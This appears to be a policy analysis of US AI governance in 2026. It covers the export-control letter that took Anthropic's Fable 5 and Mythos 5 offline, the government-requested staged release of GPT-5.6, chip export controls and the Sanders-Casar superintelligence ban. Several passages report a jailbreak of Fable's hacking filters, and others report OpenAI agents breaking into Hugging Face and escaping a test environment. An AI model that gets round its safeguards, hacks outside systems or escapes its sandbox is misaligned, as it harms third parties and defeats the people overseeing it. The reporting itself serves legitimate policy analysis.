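It would be more informative to find a developer that delayed a release, added a safeguard or rebuilt a test environment because a regulator objected. The investigations in Brussels could produce such a case. If the Commission made OpenAI keep its agents off the internet during dangerous tests, for example, inspectors could check whether the company complied and whether the agents still reached the internet.

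## The US government's control of model releases in 2026

Before the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the US government used an export rule to make one company withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a launch by asking it to. Congress had given no agency a general power to approve AI releases, and both actions came within a month of an executive order that had ruled out licensing.

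### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with hacking. President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to build classified tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer could choose together with officials. The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and public release. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered.

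A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". Both the draft and the final order reject that idea. In the final text, Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control of exports.

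### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's filters, and the government learned of it. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no immediate, reliable way to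 check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the Amazon researchers got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. Lutnick's letter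 gave no details of the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments.

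### How an export rule stopped a domestic product

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately and needs no public rule-making. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

A letter about exports could affect people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners, so Anthropic could lawfully have continued to serve them. They lost access only because the company could not tell them apart from foreign users.

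This makes export control an unreliable way to stop a dangerous model. A developer that verified its users' nationality could obey a similar letter and keep selling to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model. The letter also did not limit what American staff could do with the models inside the company.

The government also had to treat a user's access to a model as an export for the first time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two problems with this. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say which item the models were needed for. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote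 access, which suggests legislators thought the department lacked that power.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates the objection that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a rival can distill the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the deemed export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why laborious copying should make access to an AI model an export when it does not do so for ordinary software.

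Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers its legal framework plausible on its face. A model's weights are clearly technology, and answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might be too. But neither theory easily supports what Lutnick did. The weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the flaw. Controlling dangerous answers would justify cutting off every foreign user only if the filters did not work, and whether they worked was the point in dispute.

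Lutnick's choice of regulation was also odd. He relied on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. Shortly before the launch, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave access to around 20 companies. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance.

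The public launch followed on July 9, after what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that the company waited for the government's go-ahead. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks.

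The review controlled who outside OpenAI could use the model, but the more immediate danger was inside the company. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents were already on the internet the day before the public launch.

### The argument that this is licensing

When Trump signed the June order, the analyst Dean Ball argued that its voluntary scheme would amount to compulsory approval. He considered himself proved right in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release. Adam Conner makes the fullest case for this view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the government decide what standard a model must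 meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that it chose freely.

In July, the government went further and began choosing which companies would get early access to new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews. Developers had previously made that decision themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. But when describing the return of Fable, Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

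Critics object more to how the government used this power than to the power itself. Conner thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear procedures. But officials published no standard for developers to meet. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

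Without a published standard, favouritism is hard to detect. The Pentagon had been trying since February to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This does not prove that the administration was punishing Anthropic, since Amazon's finding gave it a separate reason to act. Conner also imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the public might never find out under a secret process.

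There is also no statute authorizing a permit system. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one without support in law, but that would require someone to bring a case, and OpenAI complied after receiving only a request.

### The administration's defence

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that members asked him whether the letter had followed a complaint to the White House by Amazon's chief executive. Kessler replied that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such evaluations happen at CAISI. This may not help his case, because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

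Kessler also said that the letter had not needed review by other departments, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. He rejected the idea that more regulation necessarily means more national security. When a member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he answered that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. His answer largely confirms Conner's argument, because a scheme with a penalty for staying out is not really voluntary.

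A better defence is that the government had to act with the laws it already had. It stopped Fable three days after release, and Congress had not passed any law for such a case. If Sacks was right about the flaw, waiting for new legislation would have been reckless. An emergency can justify a hurried letter, but it does not explain why the government kept the rules secret once it had had time to write them. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August. By mid-October, it still had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

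### The accord of September 29

In the autumn the administration added commitments about how companies manage risk internally. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

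The companies will therefore have to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. Until the standards are set, an auditor can learn how a company works but cannot judge whether its controls meet the minimum. The accord is voluntary, like the June framework, but a company that signed it after seeing the events of June might reasonably be unsure what would happen if it withdrew.

### Comparison with a statutory licence

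A licensing law can be badly written, but it normally settles several matters that the government left open in the summer of 2026.

| | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Typical statutory licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None published | None published | In the law or in public rules |
| Reasons | A general risk to national security, in a private letter | Security concerns | Written findings about the application |
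| Deadline for a decision | None; the controls lasted 18 days | None; the limited release lasted 13 days | Often fixed in advance |
| Review by a court | Possible, on an untested legal theory | No formal order to challenge | A right of appeal |
| Who must comply | One company | One company | Every developer that meets the definition |

While the models were still offline, four House members, two from each party, put twelve questions to Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what would persuade him to restore access, who would decide and whether other public models had the same abilities. An aircraft developer can find most of the equivalent answers in published rules before applying for a certificate.

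Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models to pass a published hacking test. But the government can keep the questions secret and still publish the result required to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public threshold, based on computation or capability, so that developers at least know whether the rules apply to them.

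Anthropic has begun drafting a public standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. With this scale, both sides could have argued about something specific in June. But a regulator should not adopt it unchanged, because the companies writing it sell the models it would apply to.

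Companies need to know the government's reasons partly so that they know what to fix. Sacks described the problem as a flaw in Fable's filters, which Anthropic could repair. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security. If that was the real reason, no change to Fable would have been enough. To issue a written finding, the government would have had to choose between the two explanations or defend both.

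The informal process was fast. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, less than half the time a provisional order under the July FRONTIER bill could last. But the companies could not know in advance how long the restrictions would last. An order under the bill would expire unless the government justified a new one, whereas the controls on Anthropic would have continued until officials lifted them.

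Courts would probably want more protection for developers than either company received. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building First Amendment safeguards into any system that licenses model weights, whether or not weights are speech. Trump's June order, by contrast, includes a standard clause under which it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could still challenge an export letter under other laws, but it would be suing the officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release, and the lawsuit over Fable came from a customer.

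## Export controls on AI chips

The Commerce Department had applied export controls to AI hardware since 2022 when it stretched them in June 2026 by treating access to Fable as an export. The controls suit chips much better than models because chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory they need. By limiting who can buy the chips, the US government limits how much computation foreign developers have, and therefore which models they can train.

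### Which chips need a licence

The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP. It multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so this puts different kinds of arithmetic on roughly the same scale. For Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, this gives

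$$\text{TPP} = 312 \times 16 = 4{,}992.$$

The usual threshold for total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800, just low enough to include the A100. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could sell smaller chips that each stayed under the TPP limit, and the customer could buy more of them. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill that would write such thresholds into law, would cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density is at least 3.2. It would also set limits on memory bandwidth, because a fast chip is of little use if data reaches it too slowly.

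Exporting a chip above the thresholds requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. For China and other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, the bureau normally applies a presumption that it will refuse the licence. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the same presumption applies to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries, even if the chips are going elsewhere.

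### From near-refusal to conditional sales

The first controls, in October 2022, stopped sales of the A100 and its successor to China. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the government tightened the thresholds to cover those too. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the controls, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip about three times as fast as the A100, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. On the same day a court unsealed a federal smuggling case involving $160 million worth of H200s and similar chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*.

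Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, officials now decide case by case on exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have chosen the limit to let it through.

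The seller must show that exports will not delay any American order, and that China will receive no more than half as many units as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

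The volume limit is high compared with what a single training run needs. If American customers had bought 200,000 H200s, China could buy 100,000. Running at half their peak speed, these would perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in a little over three weeks. In practice, few chips are sold under the rule because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

*Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported concern in June 2026 that a loophole had let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, through overseas subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued guidance on May 31 confirming that such sales needed a licence. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in enforcement, though some officials denied there had ever been one.

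### The chip provisions of the defence bill

Congress is now close to taking some of these decisions away from the president. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included three bills on chips, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Nvidia, with support from the White House, had helped remove a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill.

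*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the negotiated terms of three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. It would also address Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act deals with chip-making equipment.

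| Chip | Approximate TPP | Sale to China under the January rule | Under the defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case by case | Case by case, but Congress has 30 days to block a licence |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case by case | Case by case, but Congress has 30 days to block a licence |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial | No sales for at least 18 months |

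In practice, the bill would change who can relax the control on Blackwell chips. The administration can currently permit sales by issuing another rule, as it did for the H200, but under the bill it would have to wait or ask Congress.

The Senate's April version was stricter. It would have cancelled existing licences and refused new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. To cover chips designed to fit just under the limit, it would also have lowered the TPP at which sales were forbidden, from 21,000 to 4,800, for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026. By July the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's sponsor, was presenting the bill as a way to make the January rule permanent.

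### The machines that make chips

China could avoid all these limits by making its own chips, so the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories rely on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. With these, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, is stuck at a 7-nanometre process, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018.

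Deep ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking machines need constant maintenance by the engineers who build them, so a supplier keeps some control over a machine after selling it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, argues that tighter sales rules and an end to servicing could, within a few years, make obsolete the machines relied on by Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips.

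According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the bill aims to preserve the main American equipment controls and to bring allies' rules into line with them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls, extendable once by 90 days. If an ally did not, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports, on the legal basis that the machines contain American parts or depend on American technology. Any amount of American content would be enough. The controls would cover every immersion DUV machine, the most advanced DUV type, and would lapse after five years.

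Negotiators have since softened the servicing provision. The original bill would have banned ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, but the revised version would allow it with American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to resist the restrictions. Chow (2026) reported in July that Beijing had also objected, calling the three bills a threat to global supply chains (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

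### How far behind China is

In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated the American share of the world's deployed computing power at more than 70%. That leaves less than 30% for China and all other countries combined, so China's share is probably well below 30%.

China's own production of AI chips adds little to its supply so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced factories to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and a third of that would be enough for millions of Huawei's processors. Memory is therefore the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but thinks Huawei's chips will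 still be three to four years behind Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar figure for 2026 and expects Huawei to fall further behind, from 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 2% in 2027. It generously assumed that Huawei would go from making 800,000 chips to 4 million over the same period. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for only about 600,000 of Huawei's best chip in 2026. But the forecast also depends on Nvidia, whose total output must grow more than twelvefold in two years if Huawei makes five times as many chips of the same speed and its share still falls from 5% to 2%. A slump in American spending on AI would narrow the gap even if China made no progress.

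China is much closer in models than in chips. Its best models trail the leading American ones by months, and by Anthropic's account Kimi K2.7 could exploit the same vulnerability as Fable. Better algorithms explain part of this. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Salvador's sources estimate, a developer with $1/r$ of a rival's computation can match the rival's current model after about

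$$8 \log_2 r \text{ months.}$$

A tenfold disadvantage in training compute puts a developer about 27 months behind, and a twofold one only eight. So either China's largest training runs are not ten times smaller than America's, or its developers also benefit from published research and from training on American models' answers. A country short of chips can still use many of them for one training run, but it will have more trouble serving hundreds of millions of users or running huge numbers of AI agents to do research. The shortage could matter more as AI does more of its own development.

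Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators in December that people also smuggle computers containing its chips into China. At about $30,000 per chip, the $160 million case would involve roughly 5,000 chips. Running at half their maximum speed, these could train a model using $10^{25}$ FLOP in about seven weeks, but $10^{26}$ would take 15 months. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, took part in efforts to smuggle Nvidia's products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A Chinese company may not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them in another country.

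### A lead, and what to do with it

The safety argument for controls is that a country with a comfortable lead can test its models properly, or delay a dangerous one, without losing to a rival that does neither. Even a few months could be enough for a serious evaluation. But the lead only helps if someone uses the time for testing or delay, and controls do not slow the competition between American companies, which are often closer to each other than to any Chinese developer.

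Amodei argues that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and manufacturing equipment freely among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, help defend each other, and reject the use of AI for repression. Other countries could join by meeting the same standards, and ideally all eventually would. Amodei credits existing controls with much of the American lead and calls the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills a good first step.

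The coalition's safety rules would reach further than any national law, because countries would have to accept them to get chips. A developer could not easily escape the rules by moving abroad. The plan is in some tension with the MATCH Act, because Amodei describes members as sovereign states with full authority over their own affairs, while the bill would impose American controls on an ally that had not agreed within 150 days.

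The comparison with swordsmen also shows why China might not wait for an invitation to negotiate. A government that expects a rival to gain that kind of military advantage has good reason to build its own chips, steal models and distrust any such offer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors, but that does not make the argument wrong.

### A spur to Chinese industry

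Before the controls, Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Nvidia's market share there has since collapsed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip sales to grow by at least 60% in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Critics conclude that the United States has given up a market whose revenue now funds a competitor's research. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in a recent quarter from less advanced chips in China, but has told investors to expect no further revenue from the country.

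The objection that export controls push China to build its own chip industry is weaker if China would have done so anyway. Its government wanted a domestic industry long before 2022 and might have subsidised one without the controls. The April text of the OVERWATCH bill included a request for the administration to determine whether China would reduce its efforts if it could buy American chips, which suggests that Congress did not consider the matter settled. The objection also carries less weight if the most dangerous systems arrive before 2030, because the controls will have worked during the years that count, even if they leave China with a stronger industry afterwards. If AI develops more slowly, the critics have the better argument.

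Scissors and Wong (2026) argue instead, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, that Washington has been protecting loopholes China can exploit. Half-enforced controls could well be the worst choice, because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei while still letting American chips through.

### No effect on the safety of American models

A chip licence depends on who the buyer is and how fast the chip runs, whereas a licence under an AI licensing law would depend on whether a model is safe enough to train or release. The laboratory that checks an H200 before export measures its speed and memory, and the January rule does not require anyone to test the models that the buyer trains on it. An American company can buy the same chip without a licence. The condition about American orders also helps domestic developers, however careful they are, by putting them first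 in the queue.

OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July, is an American company with legal access to its chips. Even the strictest chip controls would not have made its test environment harder to escape. The controls also do little to limit the use of a finished open-weight model, which runs on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

A government could combine export controls with safety rules by attaching conditions to chip licences. For example, a licence could require a foreign data centre to admit inspectors or refuse to host untested models. This would extend safety rules abroad, much as Amodei's coalition would, but the government would still need a separate law for domestic developers.

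### Bargaining with chips and counting them

Export controls could also help bring about a treaty, because the United States can offer access to chips in return for limits on dangerous AI. This offer is most valuable while Huawei's output is small. So far the government has used this leverage for other purposes, including the 25% fee. The MATCH bill, as introduced, has a procedure for lifting controls on an ally that adopts its own, but none for relaxing them if China accepts safety commitments. If Congress fixed the controls in law without such a procedure, negotiators would have little to trade.

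The tools for catching smugglers could also show how many chips each country has and where they are. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded question from a server in a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of $t$ seconds puts the chip within

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is 300,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow network makes the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Smugglers could still cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and leaving another device in Singapore to answer for it, and a chip that someone has switched off does not answer at all.

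Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits. This tracking would help auditors detect missing shipments, but not Chinese customers renting chips that stay in place.

Treaty inspectors could use a count of a site's chips to work out the largest model it could train. Ten thousand H200s running at full speed for a year could perform about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so a site with that many chips could not secretly train a model that needed much more computation than that on its own. Verifying a treaty would take much more than a chip count, and American export records would not include the chips Huawei makes for customers in China. Those chips amount to under 4% of Nvidia's output, a small part of the world's total, but most of Huawei's new production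 is in China, the country whose chips American inspectors would most want to count.

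## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the case for a ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would make it a crime to build superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules, and then require that department's permission for such work. Chip controls limit what foreign developers can build, but this bill would limit American developers too. Because the bill is part ban and part licensing law, an argument for one part does not always support the other.

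### What the bill would do

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most domains. A system also qualifies if it is capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill permanently bans building or deploying such systems, so only another act of Congress could lift the ban.

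Three weeks earlier, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had set a lower bar in a published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but show signs of approaching it. Its text, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The examples include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’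 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

The pause applies to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP or more. The EU uses the same threshold for systemic risk, while the FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher. The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

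After the pause, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. A company would submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Companies would also have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The secretary could change the definition of advanced AI as the technology develops. This scheme is close to the one in *Certified Safe*.

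The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The worst offenders could get 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees could lose the right to work in the industry for 10 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would pursue agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide and use policies such as export controls to prevent its development abroad.

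The pause could last a long time. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave an existing department 180 days to write licensing rules, but under this bill Congress would first have to set up a new department. Because that department must be "fully staffed", a president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by deciding that the department needs very few people.

Sanders and Casar argue that they are only holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites statements by Meta and OpenAI in 2025 that they would halt development if they could no longer operate their systems safely, and a similar commitment by Anthropic in 2023. These promises support the pause but give less support to the permanent ban, because each company said it would stop until it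 had adequate safeguards, and the ban would continue even if someone developed them.

When the bill was introduced, Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it had little chance in the Republican Congress. Since the Democrats won both houses in November, Casar has talked about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He hopes some Republicans would support it. British lawmakers are seeking a similar ban on superintelligence, and the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

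### Whether current models already qualify

The definition based on beating humans does not specify which humans. Leading models already do better than an average adult on most written tests, but they do less well against specialists, and worse still against a team of specialists given a month. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That term usually means AI at about the human level, so if Brockman was right, Astra might have met the summary's definition on the day it was released.

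*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) compares AI agents with professionals more concretely, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Fable 5.2 model had reached 41.3%, while its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at about 21%.

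Fable succeeded on 41 per cent of the 240 projects, or about 99. A prosecutor could reasonably call 99 professional projects in many fields a "broad range" of tasks, so Fable might well meet the definition in the summary. It does not meet the definition in the introduced text on this measure, because it succeeded on fewer than half the projects, and work that only equals the freelancer's counts as a success. By changing a few words, the sponsors may have taken the best public model out of the first definition.

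The margin may not last, given that the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. But even a score of 60% would not settle whether a system meets the Act's definition. The index leaves out work that requires talking to a client or managing people, and it doesn't specify how many "domains" exist. Superhuman ability in mathematics adds little to the total if mathematics is one domain, but three times as much if algebra, geometry and number theory count separately. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the proposal naive about the complexities of benchmarking. This criticism seems right, given that people could go to prison based on the definition.

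The other definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. A court would have to infer this from narrower abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and copying itself, with no agreed method for assessing them together.

In practice, the list of precursors would matter much more than either definition. When announcing the bill, its sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research. Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help people seeking chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, the bill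 would make the leading American models illegal as soon as it took effect.

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. But the list of precursors, unlike the pause, seems to have no compute threshold, so a biology model as small as ESM3 could be illegal if it helped someone design a pathogen. The ban also covers possession, so a university that had downloaded an open-weight model capable of skilled hacking might break the law. Criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

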